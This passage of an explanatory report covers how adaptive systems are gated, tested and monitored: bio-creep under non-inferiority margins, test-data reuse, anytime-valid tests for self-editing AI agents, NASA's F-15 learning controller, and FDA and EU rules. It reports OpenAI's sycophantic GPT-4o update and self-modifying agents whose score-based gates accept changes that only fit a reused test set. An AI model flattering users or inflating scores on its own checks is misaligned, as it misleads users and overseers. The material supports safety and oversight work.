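The other reason is tolerance, which matters even if every test result is correct. No finite test can prove that a candidate isn't very slightly worse than the current version, so testers usually set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance an update may show and still count as no worse. Suppose the filter's gate allows an update to lose up to 1 percentage point of sensitivity (the share of frauds blocked) in return for any gain in specificity (the share of genuine messages delivered). If twenty updates each lost the full point and passed,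 a filter that originally blocked 90% of frauds would block only 70%.

### Bio-creep

Drug-trial statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep, because it can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether medical software would decline in the same way if manufacturers could update it under a plan agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration. They called an update acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them rose.

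The result depends on which version the gate compares the candidate with. A policy called Reset uses the version now in use, so small losses can add up over successive updates. Baseline uses the original version, which limits the total loss but allows an update to erase all later gains. If sensitivity has risen from 70% to 90%, Baseline will still accept a candidate with 72%.

Feng and colleagues designed two stricter policies that compare each candidate with every version approved so far. If the tests are right, neither measure can fall more than 5 percentage points below the best level any approved version has reached. The comparisons start with the oldest version and stop at the first failure, so a bad candidate can get through only by passing the first comparison it should fail. If each comparison has at most a 1% chance of wrongly passing a candidate, the whole series also has at most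 a 1% chance of doing so, however many old versions there are.

The stricter policies also limit errors over time, but they count those errors differently. One limits the bad approval count, the expected number of unacceptable updates approved within a recent window. Each candidate's tests use up part of an error budget. For example, a budget of 0.2 covers 20 candidates at 1% each. When a test drops out of the window, its share returns to the budget. If tests never dropped out, the budget would run down and later candidates could almost never pass.

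The other policy ties the limit on bad approvals to the number of confirmed improvements. An approved version becomes a benchmark if further tests show that it is better than the last benchmark, with no margin for losses. The policy keeps the average number of bad approvals to at most 20% of the sum of one and the average number of benchmarks, and it limits mistaken benchmarks in the same way. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate approvals by alternating between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

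The policies were tested in simulations, each run 50 times. In the first, the manufacturer proposed a model at each of 200 time points. Each proposed model was 2.5 percentage points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every proposal was acceptable by itself, but accepting two in a row lowered both measures. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternated between declining for ten and improving for ten, up to time point 100.

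| Policy | Updates approved, steady decline | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Updates approved, ups and downs | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% |
| Limit on bad approval count | 1.0 | 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% |
| Limit on bad approvals per benchmark | 0.9 | 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% |

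Reset lost about seven percentage points in the first simulation, and Baseline missed much of the available improvement in the second. The stricter policies did well in both, but their main drawback is delay. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained a model as data accumulated, and the bad-approval-count policy ended with a sensitivity of 95.2%, almost the same as the 95.8% from approving everything. But its average sensitivity over the simulation was 82.5%, compared with 92.2% from approving everything. Patients who used the software before the better updates were approved would have had worse predictions because the policy required stronger evidence.

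### If the population changes

The guarantees assume that the patients and the source of data stay the same. Feng and colleagues found that the bad-approval-count policy still worked when performance varied over time but the same models remained acceptable. It failed when the models' ranking kept changing. In that simulation, a candidate that looked better when tested was worse afterwards, and the policy's final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model left unchanged.

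*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the assumption of a constant population with a weaker one, that no model's average loss can rise by more than a known amount over a short period. The system may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. The filter could do this by delivering a message with a warning. The method runs several approval policies side by side, from approving everything to never predicting, and gives more weight to those that have done well, much as Hedge does with blocking thresholds. It guarantees that the average loss stays below the penalty for declining plus a margin.

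Feng tried this on the records of intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019, with a model that predicted deaths in hospital and was retrained every three months. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The new method's average loss was about 0.08. Approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but has no guarantee. The new method needs correct labels in every period. Like a regret bound, its guarantee covers all the periods together, not each version separately.

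### Reusing the test data

Each of these policies tests a candidate on data collected after the manufacturer proposed it. Collecting and labelling new data takes time, so a developer may prefer to reuse the same test set every week. But the developer sees the results and uses them to choose the next candidate. After enough rounds, the candidates fit the peculiarities of that test set, and their scores rise faster than their real performance.

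Many self-modifying agents test their own updates automatically and keep any change that raises the score on a small fixed test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that edited their own instructions, using the same 40 maths problems to decide which changes to keep and 120 others to check the outcome. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of them brought no improvement on the other problems, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points. Scores on only 40 problems were very noisy, so a larger test set should do better, but it would only postpone the problem.

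One remedy is to tell the developer less about each test's result. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) points out that if the developer receives only coarse results, such as "approved" or "not approved", the possible courses of development form a tree. Over ten tests, a developer with a fixed strategy could produce 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different candidates, and the tester can correct for all of them in advance. If the developer saw exact scores out of 3,000, each test could have 3,001 results and the tree would be far too large. Dividing a 5% risk equally among 1,023 candidates would leave about 0.005% for each test, a standard few candidates could meet. The paper uses a more efficient scheme that spreads the risk over the tree and, after an approval, passes that test's share on to later tests.

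Another remedy is to draw a new random sample from a large fixed pool after freezing each candidate, as Wu and colleagues did with their images. This gives a valid estimate of the candidate's accuracy on the pool, even if some images appeared in earlier samples, but it doesn't show how the candidate will do on anything outside the pool.

### Stopping at any time

Stopping an ordinary significance test as soon as the evidence looks clear saves the effort of judging more messages, but it makes false approvals more likely. A tester who recalculates after every message and stops at the first p-value below 5% will approve a worthless candidate much more often than 5% of the time, because each recalculation is another chance to get a low p-value by luck.

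ZayxShawn's method avoids this by treating the test as a betting game. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets half of what they have on the candidate each time the two versions disagree. The money grows by half if the candidate is right and halves if it is wrong. The gate accepts the candidate when the money reaches 20 units.

If the candidate is no better than the current version, the game is fair at best, so the average amount of money never rises above the starting amount of 1. If more than 5% of such games reached 20, the threshold for acceptance, and stopped there, those games alone would bring the average above 1. The chance of ever accepting a candidate that is no better is therefore at most 5%, however often the tester looks.

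Eight wins in a row are enough to pass, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. In the earlier example, 28 wins and 12 losses give 1.5²⁸ × 0.5¹², or about 20.8, so the candidate just passes. Under the ordinary test, the chance of such a result was 0.8%, well under the 5% limit. The betting test requires more evidence because the tester can stop at any time.

When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among many useless changes, the betting test accepted only that improvement in all five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did the same, so the experiment doesn't show that betting is needed when the gain is obvious. The betting test's guarantee covers only one change at a time, so with 20 useless changes, the chance of accepting at least one can be as high as 64%.

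### An error budget for the whole series

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of ever accepting an update that brings no improvement, over any number of updates. They do this by making each test stricter than the last. If the total risk is 5%, test number *k* gets

5% / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

The first test is allowed a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%, so the total never exceeds 5% however many tests are run. In the betting game, the tenth candidate must therefore reach 2,200 units instead of 20, which takes 19 wins in a row instead of eight.

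The shared budget makes real improvements hard to prove. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test with at most 512 observations had a 28.7% chance of recognising a modest improvement at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. In their synthetic simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a mistaken approval from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the mistakes it prevented were approvals of updates that made no difference, and the systems performed worse than with a separate 5% test for each candidate. The shared budget may be too strict for a filter that updates every week. It makes more sense where a single bad update could do serious damage.

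In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) uses a fixed error budget for coding agents whose main model stays frozen. The gate is only one of the system's mechanisms. With all of them in place, one model solved 28 of 52 programming tasks instead of 24. Wu and colleagues note that Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) sets a less demanding target. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad updates among those it accepts. One bad update is a smaller share of 20 accepted updates than of two, so the gate can be more lenient with the next candidate after each acceptance. It also gives less weight to a good result on a test example that may have appeared in an earlier round.

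Researchers tested TRUST on agents that edited their own instructions, memory and ways of working over 30 rounds, using three benchmarks and two language models. On average, 45.59% of the updates accepted by the "keep it if the score rose" rule brought no improvement, compared with 2.78% of those accepted by TRUST. TRUST had the higher final score in four of the six combinations of benchmark and model. Two gates that limited the chance of making even one mistake accepted almost no updates.

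The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set it to allow up to 30% bad updates, and counted an update as bad only if it lost at least 10 percentage points compared with the version before it. A series of updates that each lost nine points would satisfy it, so TRUST doesn't rule out bio-creep, though the largest average drop from an earlier peak in the experiments was 0.27 points. The correction for reused examples also depends on a number that the tester must choose, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from the data.

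Guarantees of this kind weaken when use changes. Cai and colleagues prove that under their rule the gains from successive updates add up, minus the total change in the mix of tasks over those updates. A large enough change cancels the guaranteed gain.

### The GPT-4o update

A gate can detect only what its tests measure, however good its statistics. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 had passed a gate with most of the steps described above. OpenAI's staff trained that update, partly on users' ratings, and decided to release it. A system that learned autonomously from the same ratings could fail in the same way without anyone deciding to release the update.

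According to OpenAI, its review included offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and experts talked to the model in what staff call "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small A/B test then recorded ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

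The experts' unease about the model's behaviour was the only warning, and OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable A/B test. A larger test of the same kind would probably have produced the same result, only more precisely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement from OpenAI, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short trial that counts approving clicks also relies on short-term feedback and misses those changes.

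The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

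OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was the testers' judgement. It still expects its evaluations to miss some problems that appear only in real use.

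## What can monitoring and limits add while the system runs?

An update gate needs time to hold a new version back, and a filter that changes its points after every correction leaves no time for that. A version that passes the gate may also fail on messages nobody tried. Designers can't test the learner completely, so they can put it inside a simpler system that they can test much more thoroughly.

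A run-time monitor is a separate check that watches the system in use and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. For the filter that learned from three correct fraud reports to block 35% of all messages, a monitor could count how many of the last 200 messages the filter blocked. In an ordinary week the filter blocks about 5% of messages, or 10 in 200. If the count passes 30, the monitor restores the original points and stops the learning until a person has investigated. The count is always a whole number from 0 to 200, so a tester can check the monitor's decision for all 201 values, and the results hold whatever the filter has learned.

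The monitor reacts after about 70 messages. By then, the filter has wrongly blocked about 21. The monitor would never react to a filter that blocks the usual 5% of messages, even if all the blocked messages came from hospitals. The filter with its original points also lets some fraud through, but testers know how it behaves, so it is a reasonable fallback.

Designers can also limit what the learner does without switching the learner off. For example, the filter might block at most 40 messages a day, then deliver any more that it would otherwise block, with a warning attached. Unlike the ranges on a filter's weights, this limit restricts only the effects of learning.

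### NASA's learning flight controller

NASA and Boeing tried this approach on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in the Intelligent Flight Control System programme. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) dates the programme from 1999 to 2009. A jammed or broken control surface changes how an aircraft responds to the pilot's stick, and the engineers wanted a neural network to learn the new response in flight and compensate for it.

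The first design had two kinds of network. Engineers trained one before flight to estimate numbers that describe how the aircraft responds, such as how strongly a movement of the tail pitches the nose, and then fixed its weights. Other software estimated the same numbers from the aircraft's actual motion. After damage, the two sets of estimates would differ, and the second kind of network, which kept learning during flight, would learn the difference. According to Tech Briefs, the engineers let it learn only from estimates that passed a confidence check, based on the estimates' statistical uncertainty and how strongly the aircraft was responding.

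In their 2002 verification report, Mackall and colleagues concentrated on the pre-trained network and said they did not cover online learning comprehensively. Engineers could check whether the pre-trained network's outputs stayed within valid ranges and whether they jumped unexpectedly between the wind-tunnel measurements used in training. Mackall and colleagues added a check on how long the online network took to adapt, but NASA was still looking for methods to verify that network.

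The online network flew in 2003, but Emami and colleagues note that the controller did not use what the network learned. This was a cautious way to gather evidence, because the network received real flight data but its errors could not affect how the aircraft flew.

In 2006 the team began flying a design in which the network did affect the controls. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with the desired one and corrected the error. The network added a further correction and adjusted its weights 80 times a second to reduce the error that remained. The network was tiny by current standards. The diagrams in Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, show 23 weights: seven for pitch (nose up or down), six for roll and ten for yaw (nose left or right).

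Proving the controller stable was difficult even though its network had only 23 weights. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) mentions a proof that the network's weights and the controller's error stay within bounds. But *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results* (Burken and Larson, 2009) reports that the project's attempt to verify stability by such methods was not conclusive. Even a correct bound on the error can be too loose to protect the airframe.

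### One bad command, step by step

The team therefore assumed that the network could at any moment produce the worst possible command, a "hardover", which is a sudden and sustained command to move a control surface as far as it will go. The network ran on one computer with no backup, while the conventional controller and the safety limits ran on four redundant flight computers. The pilots required that disconnecting the network never change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity.

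The first monitor set fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration, speed and roll rate. In a simulated nose-up hardover, it disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration was unacceptable but never reached the monitor's limit, so the monitor did not disconnect the network.

Larson and colleagues then added a "floating limiter", which checks the network's command before the aircraft has had time to respond. It keeps a window around the command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed, but the window itself can move only slowly. Suppose the network suddenly commands a strong nose-up pitch and holds it:

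1. The limiter passes the command only as far as the edge of the window.
2. A timer starts, and the limiter sends the network a signal to stop learning.
3. The edge creeps towards the command. With no damage to compensate for, it moves so slowly that after a tenth of a second the permitted command has grown by only 0.1 degrees per second squared. The outer limit is 300.
4. If the command has pressed against the edge for a tenth of a second, or eight readings, the flight computers disconnect the network.
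5. Conventional control takes over, with a one-second fade to avoid a jolt.

A command beyond the outer limit disconnects the network immediately. With the floating limiter, acceleration in the nose-up simulation peaked at about 2.3 g instead of 10.5 g.

A jammed tail surface requires a large, lasting correction, which such a tight limiter would wrongly treat as a hardover. The team therefore let the window move faster after a failure, up to 850 times faster in the roll axis. They set its speed according to the type and size of the failure, which they knew because they had programmed the failure themselves. After real damage, the system would need another way to identify the type and size of the failure.

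### Tests before flight

To check the limiter, the engineers simulated the manoeuvres they planned to fly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run put more than 80% of the design limit load on part of the airframe, they flew that test only if further runs, using recorded inputs from a human pilot, stayed within 80%. In one of these simulations, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

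This method tests the response to a bad command, whatever the network might have learned to produce it. Testers therefore don't have to cover the too many possible learning histories, although they still test only a sample of moments and manoeuvres. The team also tested only a small subset of the possible configurations, which Bomben, Smolka and colleagues put at about 450 in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

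The engineers first wanted a monitor that calculated the loads on the airframe during flight. The calculation needed more memory than the flight computer had, and they later decided it would not have been accurate enough anyway. Instead, they restricted the 2006 flights to conditions where they predicted loads of at most 70% of the design limit. Most measured loads stayed below 70%, but a few on the ailerons (the wing surfaces that control roll) reached 84%, so the margin was useful.

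### What the flights found

In the hardest tests, the flight computers froze the left stabilator, one of two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then raised the nose with half the usual force and also rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). With no failure, both gave a 2 for holding position precisely. With the stabilator frozen, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for the same task:

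| Frozen position | Pilot | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position for level flight | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Normal position for level flight | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network did not consistently improve results. In its best case, with pilot A and the surface 2 degrees away, it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But pilot B twice got into a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections help keep the aircraft rocking. The sample was small, with only two pilots, and they were learning too. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 between flights without help from the network.

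Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation partly to a safety precaution. The network ignored errors below a certain size, called the dead zone, so that it would not constantly adapt to small disturbances. The engineers had set the dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. The roll errors during the oscillation were smaller than that, so the network did not learn from them. One weight stayed at −0.15, although calculations showed that −0.5 would have restored a normal roll response. A smaller dead zone might have allowed the weight to reach that value, but would also have made the network more sensitive to noise.

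The floating limiter did not protect against the oscillation, because it reacts to a command that persists in one direction, and an oscillating command keeps reversing. Burken and Larson count 14 times that the limiter disconnected the network, but they don't separate real faults from false alarms. In simulation, the limiter had sometimes disconnected a healthy network moments after it was switched on.

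The network did better with a different simulated failure, in which altered canards, the small surfaces in front of the wings, made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In formation flight, pilot A's separate rating for oscillation improved from 4 to 1, the same as with no failure. Emami and colleagues also report that a later version of the network brought a significant improvement. But they conclude from the programme that adaptive control's complex design and unpredictable behaviour in unexpected conditions are serious concerns, particularly in aircraft with people on board.

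### Monitoring the learning itself

Other researchers used F-15 simulators to develop monitors for the network's inputs, its learning and its outputs.

In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues checked the inputs with novelty detection, which looks for data unlike anything in a set of normal examples. They calculated a boundary around 800 readings from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, then simulated a jammed stabilator and an aileron that had lost half its surface. The novelty score rose after each failure, and rose higher for the damaged aileron.

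However, the network was meant to learn from failures, so blocking all unfamiliar data would have made it useless. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (2006), a follow-up by Liu, Cukic and colleagues, distinguishes a brief disturbance from a lasting failure by how unfamiliar the data are and how long they stay that way. Only the failure data should then reach the network.

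Both studies used ideas from the stability theory of the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov to monitor the learning. A Lyapunov function is a number calculated from the state of a system. It is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and it never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, a system that starts close to the desired state stays close to it.

For a simple example, suppose each update removes a fixed fraction *g* of a learner's error *e*:

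next *e* = (1 − *g*)*e*

Take *V* = *e*² as the candidate function. Then

next *V* = (1 − *g*)²*V*

*V* shrinks at every step if *g* is between 0 and 2. With *g* = 0.5, the error halves each time. With *g* = 2.5, each update overshoots, so an error of 1 becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in size. Checking *g* is therefore enough to tell whether the error will keep shrinking over any number of updates.

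Proving this in advance for a real network in a damaged aircraft is much harder, but a monitor can calculate similar functions during flight and raise an alarm if they stay high. Liu and colleagues built four, which measure how well the network's internal map matches the data it receives. All four jumped when the stabilator jammed, then fell to nearly zero after about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to fall when the aileron was damaged. These results come from two failures in a single simulator. The functions also measure only the network's fit to its data, so they would presumably be just as low for a network that had learned a faulty sensor's readings perfectly.

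The follow-up found that these monitors don't suit a network that learns from stored batches, because they are designed to react to rapid changes from one reading to the next. For batch learning, it uses a "validity index" that measures confidence in each output.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues calculated a confidence interval around the output of the 2006 type of network. In their simulation, the interval was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply after a canard failure and narrowed again as the network learned. A controller could rely less on the network when the interval is wide.

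An aircraft can handle badly even when the interval is narrow or the network has settled. In the formation flights, the roll weights changed very little while pilot B struggled with the oscillation. A monitor that checked only whether learning had settled would probably have raised no alarm.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor that waits for more evidence gives fewer false alarms but reacts later. This trade-off can be steep. Suppose a monitor on the message filter calculates every hour what share of messages came from unknown senders, to detect distribution shift such as December's surge in parcel notices. In normal times, the share crosses a warning line in 5% of hours. After a moderate shift it crosses in 50% of hours, and after a large one in 90%.

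The monitor raises an alarm when the share has been over the line for *k* hours in a row. If each hour has an independent probability *p* of crossing, the average wait for an alarm is

(1/*pᵏ* − 1) / (1 − *p*) hours

| Hours in a row needed | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, moderate shift | Average delay, large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 2 | 17.5 days | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
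| 3 | 351 days | 14 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 4 | 19 years | 30 hours | 5.2 hours |

Waiting three hours instead of one makes false alarms about 420 times rarer but detection of a moderate shift seven times slower. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the alarm triggers. If the system only delivers suspicious messages with a warning for a day, a false alarm every 17.5 days does little harm. If it discards months of learning, waiting three or four hours would be better. A company that ran a separate monitor for each of 10,000 users would still get about 28 false alarms a day with the three-hour rule.

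Real hours are not independent. For example, a shop's advertising campaign might raise the share all afternoon, and false alarms would then be more frequent than the table suggests. The monitor detects only changes in who sends the messages, so it would miss the local bank's genuine payment requests if the bank were already in people's contacts. Detecting that shift would require another measure, such as how often recipients release blocked messages.

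The F-15's limiter used the same kind of rule, with eight readings in pitch and 20 in roll and yaw. It took 80 readings a second, so the wait was at most a quarter of a second.

### When a monitor can guarantee safety

A monitor can guarantee that a particular harm won't happen only if it measures something that reliably reveals the danger, acts before the harm occurs, and switches to a fallback that is safe in that situation. The monitor, limits and fallback must also work correctly, and the learner must not be able to change them.

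The F-15 came fairly close to meeting these conditions for hardovers. The limiter could not measure the load on the airframe, but it could measure the command that would cause the load, and simulations showed how the two were related. It acted within a fraction of a second. The conventional controller could fly the aircraft, and the engineers had ruled out larger stabilator failures partly because switching to that controller would then have jolted the aircraft too violently. This is strong evidence for the situations that were simulated, but not proof for every flight. For oscillations, the limiter did not meet the first condition.

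An aircraft's motion suits this approach because a small set of numbers describes it and physics limits how quickly those numbers can change. Engineers can also specify the conditions in which the system may operate. The F-15's flight computers disconnected the network if the aircraft flew below 15,000 feet, above 35,000 feet, or faster than 95% of the speed of sound.

Such a range is part of a system's operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn against assuming that safety guarantees hold outside this domain. In one of their examples, a car's sign reader designed for Europe encounters a Chinese road sign, which is outside the domain. The reader might also misread a European sign that was rare in its training data, or one it failed to learn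 despite enough examples. Novelty detection has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign, but it could easily miss the sign the reader failed to learn, because that image looks like the training data.

Hodge and colleagues note that the domain of a fully autonomous car covers the whole real world. Similarly, hardly any text falls outside the domain of a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

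It is also hard to decide what a chatbot monitor should measure. The problem with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, was a pattern across many conversations, even though any single compliment might have been harmless. Whether an answer did harm depended partly on who read it.

A chatbot can hold back an answer while a monitor checks it, so the monitor can often catch a fault in a single message before the user sees it. A fault that shows only as a pattern across many messages takes longer to catch. Users had been reading the flattering answers for days by the time OpenAI's staff noticed the flattery.

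The older version was a reasonable fallback for ChatGPT, but a safe fallback isn't always available. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a company's files, some may end up missing. Refusing to answer can be harmful too, for instance when someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding.

The conditions are easier to meet for a narrow rule about text. For example, a monitor could block an agent from sending any message that contains one of the strings Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted in password files. This would stop exact copies however much the agent had learned, but not a password written backwards.

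## What evidence do regulators ask for?

A company that makes medical devices or aircraft parts has to convince a regulator that its tests and monitors are good enough. For an adaptive system, the regulator could approve one tested version, approve a procedure for changing the system, or require that learning stop before anyone uses it.

One hypothetical update shows how these choices differ. A program reads hospital scans, gives each a score from 0 to 100, and flags a scan for a doctor if it scores at least 50. After release, the program learns from doctors' diagnoses, and an update lowers this threshold to 45. Suppose a test set has 10,000 scans, of which 100 show the disease:

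| Threshold | Diseased scans flagged, of 100 | Healthy scans flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90 | 495 |
| 48 | 92 | 594 |
| 45 | 94 | 792 |
| 40 | 96 | 1,386 |

Moving from 50 to 45 finds four more cases and causes 297 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with an unnecessary follow-up, so someone has to decide in advance what trade-off is acceptable.

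### The FDA's change plans

In the United States, a company generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A new application for every update would be impractical for a program that retrains each month. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve planned changes along with the device.

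The company proposes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. FDA replaced that text in August 2025 with an edition that keeps the same three parts. Plans are optional, and the guidance isn't legally binding.

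The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify and validate. In the 2024 text, suitable changes include retraining to improve measured performance, accepting images from new makes of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of the patients the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA also expects that most changes to the approved conditions or patients will be too hard to judge in advance, so a company that wanted to extend a scan reader from adults to children would normally have to apply again.

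The protocol describes how the company will collect data, retrain the program, test it and release it for each change. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the program's developers. It compares each new version with the original and the last modified version. If a change fails for a reason connected with the plan, the company records the failure and does not release the change.

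Suppose the scan reader's plan allows a new threshold as long as sensitivity stays at least 90% and specificity at least 94%. A threshold of 48 passes, with 92% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The proposed threshold of 45 finds more cases but fails because its specificity is only 92%. The company would also need a larger test set. For a sensitivity of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 diseased scans, and still about 2 with 1,000.

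An appendix to the guidance lists questions for the company to consider, including several about problems that adaptive systems are prone to. For example, the FDA asks how the company will stop people from tampering with the training data and how it will avoid bias if it reuses test data. It also asks whether the program tends to be wrong on the same cases as the diagnoses used as the right answers. If the doctors miss the same ten cases as the scan reader, the scan reader will appear to have found every case, and its measured sensitivity will be 100% instead of 90%.

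The assessment of effects covers each change separately, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. Suppose the plan also lets the program accept images from a new scanner, which raises every score by 5 points. With the threshold still at 50, the new scanner adds 297 false alarms, as many as lowering the threshold to 45 on the old scanner. Together, the two changes have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 40 on the old scanner, which adds 891 false alarms. A company that tested each change only against the original device and added the results would expect 594, a third too few.

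A company will probably need a new application if it makes a listed change without following the protocol, or makes a significant change that isn't on the list. In general, departing from an approved plan makes the device unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan also generally requires an application.

In a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows faster detection if sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. Retraining makes the system 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the company can release the update without applying again. If the company wants to use a different dose of the imaging drug, it must apply again because the plan does not mention that change.

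### Can the device update itself?

The guidance covers both automatic updates and those that a person approves. At the webinar, the FDA's Nicholas Petrick confirmed that it includes "continuously learning or adaptive AI". StarFish Medical, a medical device company, says the August 2025 edition has the same scope. A plan can also allow devices in different hospitals to change in different ways if the company explains which local conditions justify the differences.

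The FDA acknowledges that automatic updates are more complex, and suggests that companies limit what the software may change. For the scan reader, such a limit could make the evidence very strong. If learning can change only the threshold, each scan's score stays the same, so the company can run the test scans once and calculate the results for every threshold. Raising the threshold can never increase sensitivity, and lowering it can never increase specificity. Every threshold from 48 to 50 therefore meets both pass marks on the test scans, and the company could let the program adjust the threshold within that range.

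The company would still have to watch for scans that differ from the test set, such as those from the new scanner. It would also lose this guarantee if learning could change the program's weights, because the scores would change and each new version would need its own test. The guidance allows continuous updates in principle, but a company that wanted to retrain a whole network after every patient would struggle to complete such a test before each release.

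### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows providers to plan changes in advance. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Before these systems go on the market, they must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For a system that keeps learning after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. If the scan reader is a high-risk system and its documentation covers thresholds from 48 to 50, a move to 48 needs no new assessment. A move to 45 would need one if it affected the system's compliance with the Act.

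Under Article 15(4), providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. The scan reader could develop the same kind of loop as the message filter. If doctors follow up only the scans it flags, it receives 495 corrections for false alarms and none for the ten cases it missed, so it learns to raise its threshold and misses more cases.

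The random 2% sample used for the filter would work badly here. Doctors would examine about 188 of the 9,415 unflagged scans in a batch of 10,000 and find, on average, one missed case every five batches. For a rare disease, the provider would do better to add to the sample scans that score just below the threshold, where missed cases are probably more common. The Act doesn't specify how many scans to check or how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable.

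Providers don't have to meet these duties yet. A 2026 amendment moved the application date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### Aviation

Aviation has its own EU safety law, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the AI Act to affect it. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work under their full oversight. EASA intends to use this early guidance as a basis for formal rules.

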